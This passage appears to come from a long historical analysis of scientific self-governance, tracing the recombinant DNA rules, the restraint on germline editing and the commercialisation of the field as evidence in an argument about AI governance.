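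NIH began asking questions before the public knew about the matter. On 8 September 1980, the director of its Office for Protection from Research Risks wrote to UCLA's chancellor that he had heard of research by Cline that might not satisfy the federal rules on human subjects. He asked, among other things, whether Cline had put DNA into human beings. UCLA sent its report in October. That month, according to the news report *UCLA to investigate geneticist* (1980), the university asked Cline to step down temporarily as head of his division. A vice chancellor insisted that the request was unrelated to any charge of wrongdoing and that UCLA just wanted time to investigate.

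An NIH committee reviewed UCLA's report, and NIH then censured Cline and withdrew research funds, as the guidelines allowed. He appealed, and in 1982 the DAB found that he had broken the rules.

NIH could take away Cline's funding and seriously damage his reputation by publicly censuring him. It could penalize him even for experiments in two foreign hospitals, because his grants and his job were both in California. UCLA had reason to cooperate because it also depended on NIH. But NIH acted only after Cline had treated both patients, and it could not fine or imprison him.

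The case is also poor evidence that scientists enforced their rules on their own. Scientists had written the guidelines that Cline ignored, but an official began the inquiry, a government board heard the appeal, and the government punished him. The rules on human subjects were federal regulations that applied whether or not an experiment used recombinant DNA.

### A city council and sixteen bills

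For most biologists, the threat from outside became real in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard had applied to build a containment laboratory there, and the mayor, Al Vellucci, who enjoyed quarrelling with the university, suggested that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The city council opened hearings on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines. NIH sent Maxine Singer to testify alongside researchers from Harvard and MIT. Residents packed the room, and the session lasted until one in the morning.

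Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month halt to experiments and for a review board of local people, including a nun, an engineer, a community activist and an ethicist. The board visited laboratories, staged a debate between Baltimore and the Nobel laureate George Wald, who opposed the research, and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. Cambridge took its advice and became the first American city to pass a law on recombinant DNA. The ordinance largely made the NIH guidelines legally binding there.

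A board of Cambridge residents studied the question for months and ended up close to the rule that the scientists had written. That result should trouble people who distrust lay control of science. The review still mattered because a laboratory in Cambridge now answered to the city as well as to its funder. Ann Arbor, San Diego and Princeton also debated restrictions.

Congress went further, at least in proposed legislation. Distillations counts 16 bills by 1978. Representative Richard Ottinger of New York proposed imprisonment and fines of up to $50,000 for breaking the NIH guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission of 11 members, most of them non-scientists, to regulate and license research facilities. The administration also had a bill. *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*, a notice from the health department's lawyers to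 universities, explained that the bill would require researchers to register projects before starting them, whoever funded the work.

Berg fought these proposals hard. He travelled to city councils, university boards and public forums, and told Congress that governing the content and methods of research would stifle creativity and put young people off the field. When a California legislator implied that Berg supported a state bill to permanently require standards at least as strict as NIH's, he replied that he was "unalterably opposed" to its intent. Singer, by contrast, argued throughout the 1970s, according to the National Library of Medicine, that only national standards could protect the public without overburdening researchers with rules that varied from place to place. Uniform federal standards would suit scientists better than differing local ones, but she did not reject outside rules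 altogether.

No bill passed. Grace notes that the federal government never adopted any other regulations on the issue, so the NIH guidelines remained. The lobbying may have helped, though bills often fail for other reasons, and the existing guidelines gave undecided legislators a reason not to act.

Outside pressure may also have delayed the relaxation of the rules. At a conference in Falmouth in 1977, specialists concluded that K12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen, which had been one of the main fears. Yet Fredrickson dates the first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978. Congress seemed ready to create a new regulator, so NIH had good reason not to look hasty. For a year or more, researchers worked under strict precautions against a danger that specialists had largely discounted. Their own judgement about safety cannot fully explain why they did so, and their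 need to keep their grants, and perhaps the threat of stricter regulation, must be part of the explanation.

Outside pressure on this scale came after the scientists' warning, and partly because of it. The public learned about recombinant DNA because biologists had stopped work and invited reporters to watch them argue. In March 1977 the broadcaster Jim Lehrer asked Berg on television whether he regretted speaking out. Berg said it had been right at the time, but that he did not know whether he would do it again. If speaking out brings years of hearings, other scientists may be less willing to do it.

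### The British alternative

British biologists took the same scare seriously, but their work ended up under a different kind of control, set by statute. After the Berg letter, the Medical Research Council set up a working party under Lord Ashby on how British science should respond. Its members included Sydney Brenner, so scientists shaped the early discussion in Britain as well. By the time Fredrickson wrote, an Advisory Committee on Genetic Modification was advising the Health and Safety Executive (the workplace safety regulator) and the environment ministry, which had legal authority over the use of the technique.

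British law also covered public and private laboratories alike, whereas the American guidelines bound only those that took federal money. It relied on the ordinary idea that an employer must not endanger workers or neighbours, which is close to what Dworkin had tried to explain to the scientists in 1975. Once people understood the hazard, a statutory regulator could do the job that NIH did in the United States. It is harder to say how any regulator could have acted in July 1974, when very few people outside the field knew that the experiments were possible.

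### Two readings of the same events

Scholars who criticise Asilomar object that the scientists, by regulating themselves, kept everybody else out; they seldom claim that biologists cheated. Sheldon Krimsky, quoted by Grace, objected that the organisers had mostly assessed the hazards of experiments they were keen to do, and had ignored commercial ventures and possible misuse. The historian Charles Weiner wrote, according to Stevens and Newman, that the meeting focused on the safety of the new tools, "on the means, not the ends". He returned to the subject in an article whose title asks whether self-regulation is enough today. *Legitimating genetic engineering*, the title of a 2001 essay by Susan Wright, another historian of the controversy, suggests that she is critical too.

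Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, makes the most ambitious version of the charge. He accepts that self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy in the short run, but argues that it has ultimately bred distrust. The Cambridge hearings seem to support him, since they began only sixteen months after the Asilomar conference. But Vellucci's feud with Harvard predated recombinant DNA, and some of the alarm came from hearing that scientists themselves were frightened.

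Some scientists who criticized the research made a similar point at the time. In testimony printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), they said they could hardly trust themselves "to be altruistic" about their own work, so they wanted people other than virologists and molecular biologists to take part.

Defenders of self-governance consider the same history a success. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, credit the NIH guidelines with four decades of successful self-regulation and attribute that success to the engagement of scientists and a genuine concern for public health. They also praise the participants' openness to other disciplines, the press and the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0*, a teaching unit on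 research that could be misused, presents Asilomar as scientists earning public trust by writing and accepting their own restrictions, and so avoiding legislation. Grace reports that Berg thought the public would have trusted scientists much less if someone else had raised the alarm.

Both sides think the scientists' rules helped to head off legislation. The federation considers this an achievement, while critics see it as the problem. The defenders overstate how open the process was. The organisers admitted reporters to the meeting, which was unusual, but scientists there outnumbered policy experts by about thirty-five to one. Members of the public got a real say in Cambridge, where the council insisted on it.

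Dworkin's assessment, written when the outcome was still uncertain, holds up better than either. He rejected the idea that Asilomar was a moral failure, since the organisers had delayed their own work and risked their colleagues' anger, and he thought it showed that self-restraint was possible. But he also thought that when scientists set the rules for scientists, people will call them foxes guarding the chicken coop, and even honest scientists have no good answer. He noticed that nobody at the conference raised the possibility of forgoing recombinant DNA research altogether. Another non-scientist who attended brought many of the original leaders back to Asilomar twenty-five years later. According to his report, carried by Genetic Literacy Project, they agreed that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because its organisers kept to questions of safety.

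### Necessary at the start, insufficient later

The second premise of the argument about AI is that biological restraint depended on scientists governing their own field. This is close to true for the first seven months. No regulator knew enough to order a halt in July 1974, and without the letter there would probably not have been one. In that sense self-governance was necessary, and it was also sufficient for a short, limited pause.

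Self-governance contributed to biologists' compliance but was not sufficient for it. Biologists observed strict and expensive precautions for years because NIH could take away their grants, and they accepted those precautions more readily because lawyers, councillors and members of Congress had shown them the alternatives. The British arrangement suggests that by then scientists' control of the rules was not strictly necessary either, although any regulator would have needed their expertise. Self-governance was strongest in raising the alarm and drafting the rules, and weakest in making anyone obey them once obedience became burdensome.

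## What has kept gene-edited embryos out of the clinic?

Biologists have held back from clinical germline editing for more than eleven years, counting from their first public appeals about CRISPR in 2015, whereas the recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s lasted seven months. Only three children are known to have been born from edited embryos, all from one scientist's project in China. Self-governance alone may not explain this apparently better record, because many governments had banned the practice before CRISPR existed, and for most of this period the technique was too unreliable for a careful doctor to want to use it.

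CRISPR-Cas9 made germline editing practical because it is easy to direct to a chosen gene. Cas9 is a protein that cuts DNA, and a short strand of RNA guides it to a matching sequence. Biologists using older tools had to engineer a new protein for each target, whereas CRISPR requires only a new guide, which they can order cheaply. When the cell repairs the cut, it often makes small mistakes that disable the gene, and it sometimes copies in a corrected sequence that researchers supply. If they inject the tool into a newly fertilised egg and it edits the DNA before the egg divides, every cell of the resulting person will carry the change, including their eggs or sperm.

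### What the scientists asked for

In March 2015, amid rumours that someone had already edited human embryos, two groups of scientists published appeals within about a week of each other. The first, in *Nature*, was *Don't edit the human germ line*, by Edward Lanphier, who ran the company Sangamo BioSciences, and four colleagues. They wanted scientists not to edit human reproductive cells, even in the laboratory. They argued that the effects on later generations were unpredictable and that a public outcry might damage work on editing patients' body cells, which changes nothing that children inherit. Sangamo was developing treatments of that sort, so its commercial interest favoured restraint, which fits poorly with the premise that self-governance needs weak commercial stakes.

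David Baltimore and 17 colleagues, including Paul Berg and the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, then wrote in *Science* that they strongly discouraged any clinical use for the time being but wanted laboratory research to continue. Their position prevailed. In December 2015 the American and Chinese academies of science, the US National Academy of Medicine and Britain's Royal Society held an international summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had settled questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad social agreement on the proposed use.

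The next summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, opened just after He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins. The organisers condemned him but also said it was time to define a responsible route towards clinical trials. The following March, Eric Lander and 17 co-authors called in *Nature* for a moratorium instead. They wanted governments to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and had broad agreement at home. Berg, who had made his own appeal in 1974, also signed this one.

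The academies still preferred a defined route to the clinic. In 2020, a commission they had convened said that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could make precise changes reliably and without unwanted ones. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious single-gene diseases and to edits that change a harmful variant into a common healthy one.

Both camps opposed any pregnancy for now and could imagine allowing one later, but they disagreed about what should come first. Lander's group feared that experts would work out how to edit embryos before countries had decided whether to do it. People who favoured a defined route to clinical use thought that a flat halt would be hard to lift and would leave researchers not knowing what standard they had to meet. Governments never adopted the moratorium. In 2023 the organisers of a third summit, in London, declared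 clinical use "unacceptable at this time", and in 2025 gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

### Journals and funders

Junjiu Huang's team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou wrote the first paper on editing human embryos. They tried to repair the gene behind beta-thalassaemia in embryos with one egg nucleus and two sperm nuclei, which clinics discard. According to the review *Genome Editing Redefines Precision Medicine in the Cardiovascular Field*, about 80% of the embryos survived the injection. The tool hit its target in 52%, and the cell copied in the supplied DNA in 14.3% of cases. Some embryos were mosaics, meaning their cells had different versions of the gene.

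Huang told *Nature*'s news staff that *Nature* and *Science* had rejected the paper, partly on ethical grounds. The journals would not confirm this. *Protein & Cell*, a less prominent journal, published it in April 2015, and it became one of the most discussed papers of the year. If Huang's account is right, his team lost some prestige through the rejections but still published the paper and got credit for being first.

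He Jiankui reportedly sent his manuscript about the twins to *Nature* and the medical journal *JAMA*, and neither published it. He badly wanted scientific credit, but the risk that journals would refuse his paper had not stopped him from doing the experiment.

Journals have kept publishing laboratory work on embryos. *Protein & Cell* published *Correction of β-thalassemia mutant by base editor in human embryos* in 2017. Six months after the Hong Kong summit, *Human cleaving embryos enable robust homozygotic nucleotide substitutions by base editors* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reported further embryo editing by Chinese groups with a co-author in Oregon. *Nature* published two such studies in 2026. The journal norm is therefore narrower than Lanphier wanted. Editors expect evidence of ethical review, and in practice they refuse only work that leads to a birth.

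Funders have even less leverage. In April 2015 Francis Collins, the director of NIH, announced that the agency would not pay for gene editing in human embryos. He said almost everyone saw clinical germline editing as a line nobody should cross, and noted that the RAC, the committee that grew out of the Berg letter, would not consider proposals for it. But the most important restriction was already law. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* explains that for three decades Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, with narrow exceptions.

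NIH has never been allowed to fund American embryo researchers' work, so it cannot threaten to withdraw their grants, as it could with recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s. Embryo researchers have learned to work without NIH money. For their 2026 study, scientists at Columbia University drew on support from a research institute in Prague, the New York Stem Cell Foundation, a Korean fund and Genomic Prediction, an embryo-testing company.

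### The laws

Europe had a treaty restricting changes to the human genome long before anyone could edit an embryo efficiently. The Oviedo Convention of 1997 allows doctors to alter a person's genome only for medical reasons and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. About thirty countries have ratified it. Britain has not, but British law makes it a crime to place an embryo with altered nuclear DNA in a woman.

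The United States blocks clinical use of edited embryos indirectly. Since late 2015 Congress has included in each annual budget a provision that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A lawful trial needs the FDA's permission, so none can begin. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the provision out of its draft, but the full committee put it back within weeks.

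Hunt reports that 70 countries have laws against the practice (*New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, CNN, July 2026). The figure probably comes from a 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues, who found 70 countries that prohibited it without exception and five more that allowed exceptions. They counted official guidelines as well as statutes, so some of these bans may carry no criminal penalty. China's ban had none when He Jiankui carried out his project.

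| In 2018 | Law | Funder rule | Professional norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No specific crime, but the FDA could not consider an application | No federal money for embryo editing | No clinical use yet; a 2017 academies' report accepted that trials might be justified one day |
| Britain | A crime to start a pregnancy; laboratory editing required a licence | Public and charitable funders supported licensed research | No clinical use yet; the Royal Society co-hosted the 2015 summit |
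| China | Health ministry rules of 2003 barred it in fertility treatment, with no specific crime | State programmes paid for some laboratory editing | No clinical use yet; the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted the 2015 summit |

The professional norm was nearly the same in all three countries, and the main differences were in the law. He Jiankui broke the norm in China, which had no specific criminal penalty for doing so. One case cannot prove that the lack of a penalty mattered, but a British scientist with the same ambitions would have needed a licence even to begin laboratory work.

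### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR to disable CCR5 in their embryos, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people naturally lack the protein and resist infection. The medical case was weak, because clinics could already prevent fathers from passing on the virus by washing the sperm. The edits also did not reproduce the natural variant of the gene. According to his own data, one of the twin girls born from the embryos still had a working copy of the gene, and the other had new mutations that nobody had tested in people.

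He knew what his profession expected. In early 2017 he wrote on a Chinese science blog that it would be extremely irresponsible to edit human embryos for reproduction before anyone had solved the safety problems. He spoke at American meetings on gene editing that year. He and several colleagues also wrote ethical principles for the field, which *The CRISPR Journal* published in the week of his announcement. The journal later retracted the paper because he had not disclosed his own experiment.

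Several American scientists knew something of He Jiankui's plans. The Associated Press reported that Michael Deem of Rice University, his former doctoral supervisor, had been present when some of the couples gave their consent. In April 2018, He Jiankui told Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, about a pregnancy. Mello disapproved and asked him not to send further news. Matthew Porteus at Stanford and Mark DeWitt at Berkeley both said afterwards that they had advised him against the project. None of them made it public. They had learned of it in confidence, and it was not obvious whom they should tell.

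In 1971 a telephone call from Robert Pollack was enough to make Berg start rethinking. He Jiankui received similar advice from more than one colleague but carried on. He seems to have expected the profession to accept his work once it saw healthy babies.

Journalists revealed the births. Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found the project listed in a Chinese clinical trial register and published the story on 25 November 2018. The Associated Press, which He Jiankui had been briefing, followed within hours. Three days later, He defended his work at the Hong Kong summit. Baltimore, who chaired the meeting, said there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

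He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, an offence not specific to gene editing, and found that they had forged ethical review documents. The court fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000, and he served three years in prison. The case also made public the birth of a third edited child. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

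More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day or so, and He Jiankui lost his standing in the field. But scientists could not have imprisoned him, and after 2019 anyone considering a similar experiment had to worry about prison as well as disgrace. It is hard to tell whether the fear of prison or of disgrace has done more to discourage imitators.

### Denis Rebrikov's announcement

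Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, told *Nature* in June 2019 that he wanted to implant embryos with an edited CCR5 gene in women with HIV. He soon changed his target to GJB2, a gene in which certain mutations cause deafness, and looked for couples in which both partners were deaf because of such mutations. All their children would normally inherit the condition, so these couples could not select an unaffected embryo.

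Foreign scientists objected strongly. Rebrikov disagreed and continued his laboratory work, but promised not to transfer an embryo without the regulator's permission. That October, Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature and endorsed the World Health Organization's position that regulators everywhere should not yet allow it. Nobody has reported a pregnancy from his work.

The Russian government, rather than other scientists, probably stopped Denis Rebrikov from implanting edited embryos. But loud international criticism of his announced plans had already alerted the health ministry. He also had trouble finding participants, because deaf couples did not necessarily think avoiding deafness was worth an experimental pregnancy.

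### The base-editing studies of June 2026

Throughout these controversies, scientists could say that the technique was dangerous. Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA, and early human embryos are bad at repairing such breaks, so they can lose a large piece of a chromosome or all of it. Base editing avoids the double cut. A modified Cas9 nicks one strand while an attached enzyme changes one DNA letter into another.

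Chinese groups had been trying base editing on human embryos since 2017. *Correction of β-thalassemia mutant by base editor in human embryos* reports that, in cloned embryos, the editor repaired the mutation in 11 of the 48 cells that the researchers could read. *Human germline editing*, a 2018 review, describes work on abnormal embryos in which researchers checked 1,187 sites where the editor might have made an unwanted change and found one. The two studies of June 2026 tested much more fully what base editing does to a developing human embryo.

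In *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, Bower, Orsi and colleagues (2026) disabled the gene NANOG in human embryos to learn what it does. At the University of Cambridge and the Francis Crick Institute, they injected a base editor into donated eggs together with the sperm. Of 28 embryos, 12 began to form blastocysts (the hollow balls of cells that appear after five or six days), close to the usual rate in fertility treatment. Without NANOG, the embryos could still form the cells that become the placenta and yolk sac, but not those that become the body, so nobody could want to use this edit to have a child.

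The team found the intended change in 39 of 46 samples from the 12 blastocysts, but only 17 had it in both copies of the gene. The rest were mosaic or had one edited copy. The researchers found no missing chromosome material in the 23 samples they checked. At ten sites where they expected stray edits, the rate was 0.15% or less.

The Columbia study, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), compared base editing directly with Cas9. The team released it as a preprint, before peer review. They targeted PCSK9, which affects cholesterol, and two genes for the fetal form of haemoglobin. They chose these genes because other scientists had already tested the guides, not for any medical purpose in embryos.

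After Cas9 editing, there were broken chromosomes at the target sites and some large deletions. After base editing, the two targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells examined. When the base editor was injected as a ready-made protein, 61% of 77 cells sequenced from 13 embryos had the PCSK9 edit in both copies of the gene, 23% in one and 16% in neither. Eight of 25 embryos developed to the last stages before implantation. When RNA instructions for making the editor were injected instead, all 19 embryos stopped growing early.

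Mosaicism and off-target edits remained problems. Seven of the nine embryos checked for mosaicism had it. This is a serious obstacle because clinics test an embryo by taking a few cells from the outer layer, which forms the placenta, and in a mosaic embryo those cells may not match the ones that form the child. The haemoglobin guide also caused edits at 11 of 14 suspected off-target sites, at one of them almost as often as at the intended target. The PCSK9 guide caused only one detectable off-target edit, at a rate below 1%.

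The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* in September, was less reassuring. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that large deletions did occur after base editing, though much less often than with Cas9. The paper's new title, as cited in AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026), no longer mentions an absence of chromosomal alterations. Dieter Egli, who led the study, said that the technique could not currently be used safely in the clinic and that he expected the findings to discourage such use. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* had warned, rightly in the case of deletions, that the early release and the press coverage would make embryo editing look safer and more inevitable than the evidence supported.

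The two teams also worked under very different oversight. The Cambridge researchers needed a licence from Britain's fertility regulator, which inspects laboratories. Columbia's committees reviewed Egli's work, but Megan Allyse, a bioethicist quoted by Scientific American, pointed out that no law required them to. In the same article, Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, described a "gentleman's agreement" that had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories. She thought the Columbia team might have broken it. The agreement was never very strict. Egli's laboratory had first tried CRISPR on embryos about ten years earlier, and a group in Oregon published research on embryo editing in *Nature* in 2017.

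### When safety is the reason

A restraint based on danger weakens as the danger falls. If people don't edit embryos because the tool breaks chromosomes, a tool that rarely breaks them removes most of the reason for holding back. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought gene editing in embryos was a non-starter, but that the new work restored the possibility of using it for treatment. If safety was her objection, she was right to change her mind in response to the evidence.

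Scientists have relied on safety arguments because safety is a subject they know, and because people who disagree about the moral status of embryos or the prospect of designer babies can all oppose injuring a child. The Asilomar organisers also limited themselves to safety, but most biologists were glad when the rules loosened, whereas many opponents of germline editing do not want it to become routine even once it is safe.

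Some safety objections will remain even with better editing tools. Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religion and ethics at the University of Chicago, told Hunt that nobody can run a trial of a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and a child. However well a gene editor works in the laboratory, someone must be the first to grow up with the edits, and problems might appear only decades later or in the next generation. Doctors went ahead with IVF even though the same was true of the first babies conceived that way.

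The dispute over medical need may therefore matter more. Most couples who carry a single-gene disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, so few of them need editing. Egli says editing is not the method of choice where a safer technique can prevent the disease. However, Jerabek and colleagues note that embryo testing fairly seldom leads to a live birth, partly because couples run out of suitable embryos. If doctors could repair affected embryos, many more couples would have reason to want editing. The preprint also mentions proposals to edit embryos against common conditions such as heart disease, for which almost any couple might be a candidate. Neither of the Columbia edits would qualify under the academies' recommendations.

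The summit organisers' other condition in 2015 was broad agreement in society, which does not depend on the quality of the tool. Bower and colleagues also insist that clinical use must not go ahead without public debate and support. But nobody has said how to measure such agreement or who would declare that it existed, so scientists would find it hard to enforce the condition by themselves.

### Norm, law and difficulty

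Technical difficulty probably explains most of the restraint among scientists who might otherwise have wanted to go ahead. Until 2026 they had little reason to think that an edited embryo would be healthy, and a doctor who cared about the child would have refused even without a rule. But the difficulty held back only people who minded a bad result. The tools of 2018 were good enough for He Jiankui, who was willing to accept the risk, to produce a pregnancy.

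Law explains most of what happened when scientists wanted to proceed. A court punished He Jiankui, and Rebrikov waited for a regulator. In American laboratories, where privately funded embryo editing was legal and only custom discouraged it, scientists edited embryos. Much of the law also predates the 2015 statements, so it cannot simply be the profession's norm written into statute.

The professional norm has still discouraged clinical use in countries with no relevant law, which neither of the others could do. R. Alta Charo, a legal scholar who signed the 2015 appeal with Baltimore, told NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that she fears patients will travel to clinics in such countries. So far nobody is known to have opened one. A scientist who tried would need skilled embryologists, and most of them would lose their reputations by helping. However,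 nobody is systematically looking for secret births, and journalists found He's project through a register he had filled in himself.

The norm is therefore a secondary part of the restraint, and it has never had to hold for long against a technique that was both safe and profitable, though it may soon have to. Most scientists still consider clinical use premature, NPR reported, but at least two American companies are working on embryo editing, and one hopes to persuade Congress to lift the ban on FDA review. Congress could do so without repealing a law, by leaving the provision out of the next budget.

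## What happened when companies entered genetic engineering?

The biologists who signed the Berg letter in 1974 had few commercial interests to protect. In the argument about AI, this is one of the conditions that made their restraint possible, but it did not last. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025, *Journal of the History of Biology*) shows that recombinant DNA began turning into a business while the moratorium was still in force. Two of the letter's signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, were central to this change.

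### A patent filed during the moratorium

In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that biologists had copied animal genes in bacteria, and that such bacteria might one day make large supplies of insulin. The article described the frog DNA experiment by Boyer, Cohen and John Morrow, a student of Berg's. Niels Reimers, a manager in Stanford's technology licensing office, read it and approached Cohen about a patent. Cohen hesitated, but Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave the financial benefits of basic research to private industry. On 24 June Cohen submitted an invention disclosure to the university.

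The Berg letter appeared a month later. Stanford applied for the patent in November 1974, about halfway through the moratorium. It could not wait much longer, because the first results had appeared in print a year earlier and the legal deadline for filing was close.

The Berg letter did not forbid any of this, since it dealt with experiments, not ownership of the methods. But Stanford's administrators knew that the letter made the patent application look bad. On 10 February 1975, two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers reported on a discussion with the university's biochemists about how colleagues would see Stanford's motives in seeking a patent while advising everyone else to "go slow". They considered handing the invention to an outside body or abandoning the application, but Stanford went ahead, and its lawyer said that neither inventor would benefit personally.

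Morrow and Robert Helling, who had worked on the experiments, refused to sign statements giving up any claim to be co-inventors. Morrow asked how Stanford could patent methods when NIH had paid for most of the work. Helling recalled that when he asked Cohen about the application at Asilomar, Cohen would not discuss it. Berg also knew about the application. According to the historian Matthew Cobb, whom Yi cites, Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the talks on safety. Most participants therefore voted on the rules for a technique without knowing that a university was trying to patent it.

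Stanford argued in its defence that the patent could make the technique safer. When scientists criticised the application at an MIT symposium in June 1976, Cohen replied that Stanford would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. This was clever because a licence could bind a company that had never applied for a federal grant. Reimers had made a more modest claim in August 1974, when he told NIH that the main safeguard against misuse was the responsible conduct of scientists.

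Stanford also asked NIH to review its policy on patents on recombinant DNA inventions, and in March 1978 the NIH director sent the university the resulting report, *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). The Patent Office did not issue Stanford's patent until December 1980, so the university had no licence to withhold from a careless company during the years when the guidelines were strictest.

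### The race to clone insulin

In March 1975, the Patent Office accepted most of Stanford's claims to the process in a first decision. In April 1976, two months before NIH issued its guidelines, Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech to make medicines with the technique. The firm Kleiner-Perkins invested $100,000, which Genentech spent on insulin research in Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Howard Goodman's group, also at UCSF, and Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard were also pursuing the insulin gene.

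This race led to the breach of the guidelines at UCSF in 1977. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher with Goodman, got the plasmid pBR322 from Boyer's laboratory. He believed it had been "approved" and did not know NIH still had to certify it. He used it to clone rat insulin DNA between 16 January and 3 March. The group discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones, and showed that one of them contained insulin sequences. The group eventually destroyed the successful clones.

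Goodman's group then reported in *Science* that it had cloned the rat insulin gene using a different plasmid, pMB9. Some people later suspected that the group had not done the experiment as described, because it finished only three weeks after NIH certified pMB9. UCSF investigated after rumours of a breach, and its report to NIH is dated January 1978, a year after the first experiments. Yi mentions no loss of grants comparable to Martin Cline's.

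Ullrich's original error could have happened in any busy laboratory, but the month of further work after 4 February is harder to excuse. Janet Hopson, who spent 95 days as an observer in Boyer's laboratory, wrote of the young scientists in the race that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". David Martin, a UCSF microbiologist, complained to *Science* that capitalism had spoiled personal relations in the laboratory. But scientists had raced each other for credit long before anyone could patent a gene, so it is hard to say how much of the haste came from money.

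UCSF depended on NIH funding, so NIH's rule bound the researchers who broke it. The commercial stake may also have given them a reason to obey, because the allegations raised doubts about whether UCSF could patent its insulin clones.

Genentech used a synthetic insulin gene instead, because cloning the natural human gene required P4 containment, the strictest level, and Boyer did not want to work in such a facility. In February 1977 he arranged for two chemists at the City of Hope Hospital near Los Angeles, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, to build the gene from its chemical components. NIH's strict rules were aimed at natural DNA from animals and viruses, which might carry something dangerous that nobody had noticed, whereas a synthetic gene contained only the sequence the chemists had put into it.

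The method first produced somatostatin, a small human hormone, in December 1977. In September 1978 Genentech's scientists used it to make human insulin in bacteria, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract. Gilbert's group was still working with rat genes in a P4 laboratory in Britain. Riggs later said that the recombinant DNA controversy had "actually influenced a change in the plan".

Making the insulin gene chemically was arguably a way round the rules, but it also removed much of the hazard they addressed. NIH had made the riskier route slow and expensive, so a company in a hurry chose the safer one. This counts in favour of the guidelines, though luck played a part, because insulin is a small protein and chemists could build its gene with the methods of 1977. A company that wanted a much larger gene might not have had the choice.

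### Rules that companies could ignore

A laboratory that took no federal money could legally ignore the NIH guidelines. Other federal agencies soon agreed to apply them to the research they supported, but in May 1977 a committee of those agencies told the health secretary, Joseph Califano, that only a new law could extend them to everyone. Congress did not pass one. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes a last and much milder attempt in January 1980, a bill from Senator Adlai Stevenson that would have required companies and other private laboratories only to notify the government of their work. Congress took no action on the bill.

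Purely voluntary restraint was already weakening by the spring of 1976, when Genentech had barely opened, so companies were not the obvious cause. Fredrickson wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists" by that spring. He was explaining why he had issued the guidelines before completing an environmental review, so he had a reason to stress the urgency, but he was also well placed to know.

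NIH let companies comply with its rules voluntarily. A company could send its plans to NIH's advisory committee, the RAC, which reviewed them much as it reviewed academic proposals and advised NIH on whether to approve them. Manufacturers grow engineered bacteria in large tanks, which raised a safety question that laboratory research seldom did, so the RAC wrote safety guidance for large-scale work. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, recalls in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted proposals.

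Trade secrets complicated the scheme. The RAC had won trust by meeting in public and publishing its papers, but companies wanted to keep their methods from competitors. As a public agency, NIH had limited power to protect the information they submitted. RAC members had to decide whether to discuss companies' proposals in private. Fredrickson urged them to review the proposals for the public good until the FDA could develop its own oversight. He was later pleased that the committee had helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory, which benefited companies as well as the public.

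Nobody knows exactly how many companies complied. Johnson wrote that "most industries" had decided to follow the guidelines but gave no count, and NIH had no power to inspect private laboratories. The evidence comes largely from companies that volunteered. Companies that ignored the guidelines had no reason to tell anyone, so the record is little help in estimating how many there were.

Eli Lilly also began its insulin project before there were any federal guidelines for large-scale production, as Irving Johnson, who led the research, noted in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology*. He then described the steps the company took to win acceptance. Lilly needed the FDA's approval to sell insulin, and a safety scandal would have endangered a valuable product, whereas a small firm that did contract research and sold nothing to patients would have had less to lose.

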